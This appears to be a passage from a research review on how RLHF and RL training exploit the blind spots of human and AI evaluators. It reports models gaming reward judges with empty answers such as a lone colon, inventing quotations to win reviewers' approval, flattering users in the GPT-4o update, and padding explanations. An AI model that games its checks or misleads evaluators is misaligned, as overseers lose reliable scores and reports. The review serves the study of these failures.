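AI reviewers can miss bugs that are obvious to someone who knows the industry. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with small Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Five had textbook mistakes, such as a binary search whose loop ended at the wrong point, and Claude found all five in every run. Another five broke an industry convention. One of these made aircraft maintenance due only after the aircraft had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, when either limit should have been enough. Across four models from three families, detection of these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

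The functions were all short, so length cannot explain the difference. The test shows that a lack of knowledge can cause missed bugs, but five bugs per set are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

Ability at the task also seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers to them. On the hardest problems, greater ability helped only once a judge was strong enough, and in some cases GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a much smaller model. The evidence for people is thinner. McAleese and colleagues noticed gaps in knowledge when they read the reviews, but neither their study nor the studies of crowdworkers compared specialists and non-specialists on the same programs.

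### Time allowed

AI judges do better when they use extra computation to reason for longer. Pandit and colleagues ran three judges at low, medium and high reasoning effort on the same proofs. Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-120B's score rose from 61 to 75, on a scale that requires a judge to do well on both correct and faulty steps. GPT-5's score rose by about 12% of its starting value. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick reviews from a smaller model made no meaningful difference. In the notation used earlier, m(b) probably fell when the budget went to more reasoning about each step, but not when it went to more quick reviews.

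None of the human studies gave reviewers different amounts of time for the same work, so they cannot show how quickly people's miss rates fall with more time. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes and Kasner's crowdworkers spent two minutes, but they were doing different tasks.

Reviewers sometimes skip laborious checks, such as reading a paper's code, and are then likely to miss errors that only those checks would reveal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and several remarked that AI reviewers had found errors by reading the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code", and that the error, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. These comments do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors, and the scientists faced the same difficulty. One admitted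 to not having read all the code, and others used an AI coding tool to check whether the AI reviewer was right.

### Errors that are cheap to check

Evaluators also miss errors that are obvious at a glance. The example of the single colon that fooled AI judges comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response matched the answer. The responses contained no answer, only punctuation marks, a blank space, or openings such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". The table gives the average rate at which five of the judges accepted ten such responses on three sets of mathematics problems.

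| Judge | Primary-school arithmetic | Secondary-school mathematics | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |

The judges accepted empty responses at rates from under 1% to almost 90%. As the problems got harder, the rate fell for three judges and rose for the other two. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain any of these differences, because an empty response is equally easy to reject whatever the question.

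An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the flaw either. On normal answers, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.90 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues noticed the flaw only because a model in training began producing these phrases instead of solutions.

Extra computation did not reliably help. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Simpler remedies worked better. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on primary-school arithmetic from 88% to zero. The researchers also trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong, and these judges accepted almost no empty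 responses. A developer can therefore close a loophole like this easily after finding it, but can't as easily fix a judge that lacks the skill to follow a proof.

People can miss obvious errors too. Schmidtová and colleagues included two easy examples to test whether their crowdworkers were paying attention. In one, an advertisement for a hotel in Dubai promised views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed both tests, although some may have failed because they marked too much, as workers often did. Two of the AI models passed.

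Tone also affects what people overlook. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive text. They thought cautious text contained more factual errors than text written with no instruction about tone, but the researchers found that it contained fewer.

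A confident tone can change how many errors people miss without changing how long each fact takes to check. Even so, the results partly fit the claim that people miss more errors when checking is harder. Crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors, which take effort to check, and most about whether a model had refused to answer, which anyone can see. Tone had no significant effect on their judgements of relevance or formatting. Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators look for shortcuts, and confidence is a tempting one when the alternative is to look something up. Repetition is an exception, because it is fairly easy to check but crowdworkers still judged assertive text to be less repetitive than it was.

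### Work with no reference standard

To measure a miss rate, someone must first establish which outputs are wrong, and this is harder when checking takes more work. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to grade their 200 proofs, about two and a half hours each, even though the graders had the official solutions. Zhou and colleagues used only questions with known answers, as did Tu and colleagues. McAleese and colleagues worked with short programs and did not study bugs spread across many lines or several files.

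Nobody has a comparable answer key for the work that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, such as an overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe, so the miss rates for that work are unknown. They may be much higher than those for proofs and short programs, but researchers cannot reliably extrapolate, because misses do not rise steadily with difficulty even in the cases they can measure.

Planting errors solves part of the problem, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. But McAleese and colleagues warn that their inserted bugs differed from those models make naturally. People also can't plant mistakes they don't understand. Asking a second expert helps only if the two experts tend to miss different errors.

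## Experiments that train models on human judgement

In 2024, Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. The study shows what can happen, but its models had only about seven billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how current systems behave.

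### More approval, but few more correct answers

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Reviewers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, reviewers had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run tests. The 35 reviewers for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 for the programming task were students who knew Python well. Wen and colleagues had dismissed recruits who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model, and they paid more for correct verdicts. For each task, reviewers judged the answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training.

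The reading model was trained twice, with different rewards. A *task-specific* reward model imitated the judgements of people who had assessed the same kind of arguments without a time limit. A *general* one imitated the judgements of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The programming model was trained on the two-test reward described earlier.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
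|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more answers after training in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely rose. A harder mix of questions cannot explain the increase in miss rates, because the rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Less effort by reviewers does not explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers still made more mistakes.

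The number of errors hardly changed but reviewers missed more of them, which points to selection for approval rather than neglect of accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true standard and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards, which suggests that those flaws caused most of the effect. The comparison is less convincing for reading than for programs, because the true-standard reward in the reading task depended only on the chosen answer, not on the quality of the argument. The arguments were therefore often unconvincing and left reviewers unsure, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

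### How the errors changed

Before training, the reading model often gave arguments that undermined its own wrong answers. One argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One reviewer read a made-up quotation full of economic figures and accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

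The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Reviewers found this code hard to read and relied on tests instead. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. Reviewers also tended to look first for lines that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind.

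Some of these changes clearly made checking harder. Tangled code takes longer to follow than tidy code, and catching a bug that five simple tests miss takes a more elaborate test. But reviewers also missed the invented quotation, which was fairly easy to disprove by searching the passage for it.

The experiment does not establish that the effort needed to check for an error predicts whether training will favour it. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare easy questions with hard ones. The design of the programming reward also made part of the result likely, because a wrong program could earn a reward only if the two simplest tests did not expose its errors. A direct test would sort the model's errors before training by how much effort they take to check, then measure which ones became more common.

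### The missing passages

The reading results also have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither reward model ever received the passage, so neither could determine which answer was right. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

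Such a model can raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively. In the earlier formula, correct answers had no advantage over wrong ones, so training did not favour them.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and told it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. When they withheld the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50%, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

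This comes close to an experiment on checkability, since the reward model can check an answer only if it has the passage. But the model in training had the passage whenever the reward model did, so the result does not show which model's access mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to read a long article. Their paper does not discuss this choice, although a table in its appendix lists the training inputs without the passage. Leaving it out also went further than limiting time, because their own reviewers had the passage even though they had only three minutes.

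The re-analysis greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF fails to improve accuracy on this task. It provides less evidence about miss rates, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. After the repairs, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody knows whether people would have found them more convincing than before. Accuracy and the share of errors that are subtle can rise together, as they did in the earlier worked example.

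The programming result is less affected, because even two simple tests can distinguish many wrong programs from correct ones. However, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit encouraged dense, unreadable code.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed what the evaluator could check. They trained a chatbot to advise shoppers choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rated the conversation as soon as the shopper had decided. In the alternative, the evaluator learned whether the product met the shopper's needs before rating the conversation. A larger language model acted as the evaluator in place of a human during training, but 200 people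 then tried the two finished chatbots.

| Rating used in training | Satisfaction at once (out of 5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | Real benefit to the shopper | Share of regretted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The real benefit was −1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if they bought a suitable product. In one example, a shopper needed a screen with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the products had it, when none did.

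Shoppers' immediate satisfaction was about the same for both chatbots, so those ratings could not show which one gave honest advice. Shoppers could not check a claim about a hidden feature when they gave their first rating, but they could easily check it once they learned the outcome. Training with information about the outcome largely removed the exploit, which is good evidence that a model will exploit claims its evaluator cannot verify. The experiment did not include false claims that shoppers could easily have checked, so it cannot show whether training favors false claims that are hard to check.

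*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from the evaluator. On shopping tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", half-truths and unverified claims. A careful reader can spot rhetoric and vague wording, but usually needs outside information to find out whether a claim is false or leaves out something important. Both kinds of misleading language became more common, so they did not have to be hard to check for training to favour them.

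### Persuasion as the score

Other researchers have optimized for persuasion directly, including with much larger models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which language models argued for political positions. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one predicted to change their opinion most. This method filters a model's outputs without changing the model.

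With two Llama models, the method moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With leading models such as GPT-4.5, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Optimization can therefore make errors more common when the score rewards something that tends to come with errors, even if it does not reward the errors themselves.

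The number of claims also affects how long checking takes. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. Even if each claim took no longer to check, checking all of them would take about four times as long.

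*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect when simulated listeners replace people. Two small Qwen3 models trained to change a stubborn listener's beliefs made about one fabricated claim per game at the start, and more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained with a stubborn listener also used false information more often than those trained with a neutral one. The models also began to apply crude pressure that people could notice without checking any facts, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

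### Longer answers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies writing style, and especially length, as the most common exploit of human feedback. This exploit is also easy to see. People tend to choose longer answers, so reward models learn to favor them, and training then produces longer answers that are no more helpful or accurate. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier example, in which Prasann Singhal and others trained a model with a reward based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its answers became longer and worse.

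Human preferences are only partly responsible for this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human preferences with those of reward models, which are trained to predict them, on features such as flattery, wordiness and vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of the comparisons, so a slight human preference for detail can become a strong preference in the reward model. In such cases training exploits the reward model rather than the human reviewer, who might well object to the result.

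Developers can correct a bias towards length once they know about it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematical answers of different lengths. An older model preferred wordy answers, while leading models sometimes overcorrected and penalized them.

Correcting a visible fault can introduce one that is harder to see. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and made more mistakes on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Misplaced confidence is harder to spot than excessive length because a reader has to know the correct answer or look it up.

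This is the clearest case in these experiments of optimization moving from an exploit that takes little work to check to one that takes a lot. It comes from a single three-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Similar shifts may have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from reward models or from training, and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that a new bias had replaced the old one.

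### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. The company reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, which a user reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

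OpenAI released the update even though the problem was fairly easy to notice. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. None of its tests before release measured sycophancy. The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

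This feedback came from users, who may respond differently from the paid reviewers in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues criticize the 2024 study but accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

Long answers and flattery count against the strict form of the exploitation claim, that training favours errors that are costly to check over other errors. Flattery probably succeeded because nobody had asked the raters to look for it, and not because checking for it would have been too costly. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, and people often like praise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of qualities that aren't scored.

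The reply is stronger for some parts of the episode than for others. A reader can recognize gushing praise immediately, but a single encouraging answer may look like ordinary kindness, and the pattern becomes clear only over many conversations. Encouragement to make a rash decision may not cause harm until weeks later, so a user who rates the answer right away is like the shoppers who did not yet know whether their product was suitable.

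The amount of work that checking takes may affect how long an exploit lasts more than whether it appears. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, and developers have corrected the bias towards length in some reward models. Nothing similar prompts them to fix a false claim that nobody looks up. After several rounds of correction, most of the remaining exploits could therefore be hard to detect, even if training had favoured exploits that were easy to detect just as much. Lamparth and colleagues observed one step of this kind. A proper test would follow a model through repeated rounds of training and repair, and record how much work it took to find each new exploit.

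## Experiments with evaluators whose errors are known

Wen and colleagues did not learn which errors their reviewers missed until training had finished. Other researchers start with an evaluator that makes no mistakes, add mistakes of their choosing, and see which ones a model exploits. This requires tasks for which a computer can determine the correct answer, so they use arithmetic, mathematics problems and simple access rules. They mostly train small models.

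### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program graded the models' answers against the correct ones, and the researchers made it misjudge some of the models' answers. A *random* error is equally likely to affect any wrong answer (or any right one). A *systematic* error depends on the question or the answer. For instance, if the evaluator accepts every answer that contains a certain word, a model can learn to use that word.

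The table gives the share of new sums that each model solved.

| Planted error | Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
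| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly caused a *delay*, in which the model learns more slowly but ends up almost as good. However, OLMo reached only 80.0% when the evaluator rejected half of the model's correct answers.

In a *plateau*, the model stops improving too early. The evaluator that accepted near misses was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so once all of them score 1, training no longer reinforces any of them.

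In a *collapse*, the model loses the ability it had. The models that got credit for "python" began to write imitation code and made up its output, since they could not run it. For the sum above, one model answered about −33.05 instead of 79.637.

Systematic false rejections did less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the evaluator rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo fooled the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

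In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) explains why random errors do so little harm. If an evaluator reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, correct answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. As in the model of Rad and colleagues, correct answers still score higher on average and no type of wrong answer scores better than any other, so there is no exploit to find.

Hou tested the effect of evaluator errors by training a one-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. Training with an exact evaluator raised the model's accuracy from 18% to 44%. When 10% of the evaluator's verdicts were reversed, two runs reached 42% and 46%. When the evaluator checked only the format of the answer, accuracy reached 26% and 23%, although about 97% of answers had the right format.

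Random errors do more harm when a developer uses the evaluator to pick one answer out of many than when they use it for training, because only training can average over thousands of verdicts. With 32 attempts at each problem, a perfect evaluator raised accuracy from 21% to 77%, but an evaluator with 10% of its verdicts reversed raised it only to 53%. If just one of the 32 answers is right, the second evaluator will also accept about three wrong ones, so a choice among the accepted answers will usually be wrong.

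A calculator can check every sum in the study by Egashira and colleagues, so a proper check would take the same effort in all of their runs. The difficulty of checking therefore cannot explain why one planted error was almost harmless and another destroyed the model's ability to add.

### Frequency and fit with the task

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how often the model already produces the trigger, and whether the behaviour that comes with it helps or hurts on the real task. They measure the second factor with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

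C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over all outputs y in Sₜ.

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*(y), the *advantage*, is the adjusted score that GRPO would give output y if the evaluator made no errors. In the earlier example of eight programs, the advantage was +1.73 for each of the two that passed and −0.58 for each of the others. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong program has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong programs has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

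To test the idea, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each phrase, they trained a model with an evaluator that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Share of sums solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
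| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"To the result" tends to appear in sensible working, such as "add 776.77 to the result". Rewarding the phrase also reinforced sensible working, so the model plateaued instead of collapsing. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions without answering. "Let me verify" also appeared with wrong answers, but it was rarer. The model dropped it as it learned to add, and the evaluator's error had little effect.

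Other results also suggest that it matters how easily a model can reach the error. A version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never wrote the word "python", so the error that had ruined the other models had no effect on it. When the evaluator accepted wrong answers of a particular length, which is hard to hit on purpose, the main effect was slower learning.

The overall error rate predicted these outcomes badly. In one comparison, the evaluator accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. The researchers then halved this region so that it lay entirely on one side of the right answer. The new evaluator accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, especially to OLMo. When errors are allowed on both sides, a model that aims for the right answer will still pass if it slips slightly in either direction, so this remains the safest strategy. Aiming too high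 becomes safer if the evaluator allows errors only above the right answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in open-ended writing. They planted a preference in an AI judge, such as for certain words or for answers that praised themselves, and trained a four-billion-parameter model against that judge. They used an odds ratio to compare how common the favoured feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

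On one set of instructions, the model was exploiting the favoured words (odds ratio 1.09) by step 116. It took until step 301 to exploit a favoured format (0.86) and until step 478 to exploit self-praise (0.53). The model never exploited two of the eight planted preferences, probably because it rarely produced the behaviour that would have earned the bonus. It was also slow to exploit the format, which it could produce only 66% of the time even when told to. All of these features are easy for a reader to see.

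### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine reachability and miss rate into a single forecast. If the policy produces a certain output with probability p, the judge wrongly accepts it with probability m, and training samples N responses per step, then the output earns a reward N × p × m times per step on average. They call this number the output's *exposure*. For example, if 2% of 256 responses are a lone curly bracket and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about 3.

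They tested the forecast with empty answers of the kind that fooled the judges in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Their small policy almost never wrote such answers unprompted (19 of 174,760 responses), and three runs that started from this natural behaviour led to no exploit in 300 steps. So they mixed empty answers into the policy's earlier training data, in amounts unrelated to how often the judges accepted them.

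In 12 of 36 runs with seven judges, the policy exploited an empty answer. The first exploit had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest miss rate in only six and was the most frequent in only two. In six more runs with two planted answers, the first exploit again had the highest exposure every time. One judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and a curly bracket on 69%, but the policy wrote the bracket much more often and exploited it first. In four other runs, where a rule blocked one of the planted answers, the first exploit had the highest exposure in three.

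Miss rates mattered more later. In three of the four two-answer runs where the first exploit had the lower miss rate, the other exploit had replaced it by step 300. Early on, an exploit only has to score above a mediocre average to gain ground. Once one exploit fills most of the responses, only a response that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the exponential of the score eventually outweighs the starting probability.

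A judge's accuracy on normal answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. This happened because the more accurate judge accepted a curly bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems, which they had originally solved about 17% of the time. None of the exploits took hold on easy problems, which the policies had originally solved about 76% of the time. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference, since empty answers are equally easy to reject on both. Lyu and colleagues point to the way GRPO compares responses. In a group of eight, an exploit has an advantage of about +2.65 if it is the only response accepted, but only +0.58 if five correct answers are accepted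 too.

Exploits appeared only on hard tasks here because there were too few correct answers to compete with them. A developer who saw this pattern might easily, but mistakenly, conclude that costly checking had caused it.

Exposure at the start only partly predicts later exploitation. According to *SimHack* (2026), the same starting policy can begin exploiting an evaluator at very different times if developers change the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem or the learning rate. A policy that rarely cheats at first may also find an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it.

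Simple bugs in checking programs can be very easy to find. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Programs with planted bugs accepted 83% of wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of faulty commands to software tools and 56% of faulty code. A search through ready-made responses found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. The arithmetic checker took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer. Making it look for a marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers cut it to zero. Ray did not train a language model, so the results don't show how soon a model in training would find such bugs.

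### Padding that the evaluator could not see

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the truth exactly on an explanation task. Their models explained why a set of rules had allowed or blocked an AI agent's use of a tool. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination. There were 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer could find every smallest set of features that settled a decision regardless of the other features.

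An explanation's true score combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the features it cites that belong to at least one of these smallest sets. Recall, R, is the share of a smallest set that it cites, using the set for which that share is highest. Apart from penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision, the score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high.

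The researchers then built seven kinds of flawed evaluator. For each, they calculated the *selection error*, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations a higher score, with ties counting as half. They also calculated how far its scores were above or below the true ones on average. The table shows some of the results for models that started with a true score of 0.731. Where two scores are listed, they come from two runs.

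| Evaluator used in training | Selection error | Average score minus true score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
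| Uses an AI judge to find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Uses a copy of the rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |

Exact training reached 0.871 on average. With the evaluator that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in one run, while the evaluator's score was 0.940. The models had learned to pad their explanations, since a long enough list always passes this check. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, so its precision was 0.375. Its true score was 0.55, but the evaluator gave it 1.

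Simply counting the cited features would have revealed the padding, since their average number rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Counting words would not have helped, because the explanations became slightly shorter. The evaluator missed the padding because its formula left out precision, even though the exact check was also automatic.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic evaluators do more damage than pessimistic ones, but their first set of runs only partly supports this. The optimistic evaluator that rewarded padding and the pessimistic one that misread features at random had similar selection errors and did about equal damage. The researchers calculated that optimism was 2.3 times as harmful as pessimism, but only after adjusting for the number of training steps that had any effect. The models' behaviour clearly differed, because only the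 evaluators that ignored precision taught them to pad. The evaluator that checked only the decision soon gave almost every explanation full marks, and 137 of its 150 training steps had no effect on the model.

A second implementation gave a clearer contrast. Misreading 15% of features lowered the true score by less than 0.02, while the evaluator that rewarded padding lowered it by between 0.08 and 0.09 in the matching run and slightly more in another. In all ten new runs that tested the padding exploit, the true score ended below that of exact training, so the direction of the effect replicated. The losses were smaller, however, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested could account for the difference. No model had more than four billion parameters.

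One of the replications suggests that a model needs some skill before it can exploit this flaw. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 at first, which is within the margin of error. After more preliminary training on the task, it lost 0.087.

An optimistic evaluator does harm only if it is generous to a particular behaviour and the policy can produce that behaviour. If an evaluator added 0.2 to every score, the addition would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score.

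### Rubrics for medical and scientific answers

Developers often give an AI judge a *rubric* for grading long answers to medical and scientific questions. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the answer names at least three symptoms. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the judges' verdicts with those of three leading AI models and did not plant any errors.

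Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three reference models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge's increase in medicine was about the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it was not limited to very small models.

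The reference models can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers, they agreed with human experts about as well as the strong judge did, so some of the strong judge's apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. The weak judge scored only about four to six points out of 100 below the strong judge on agreement with the experts, but it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria during training.

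Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted something related to, but not the same as, what the criterion required. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges.

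If optimization exploits the judge, mistakes should shift towards the kinds the judge misses most, but no such shift appeared. This is evidence against the exploitation claim but does not refute it. If the judges missed all three kinds about equally often, the earlier formula would predict no shift. Each category could also include both obvious and subtle mistakes, so the mistakes within it might have become harder to spot without changing its share of the total.

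The rubrics also had a flaw that a better judge did not fix. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong judge, the reference models preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness and 0.85 points lower on factual correctness. They were also nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

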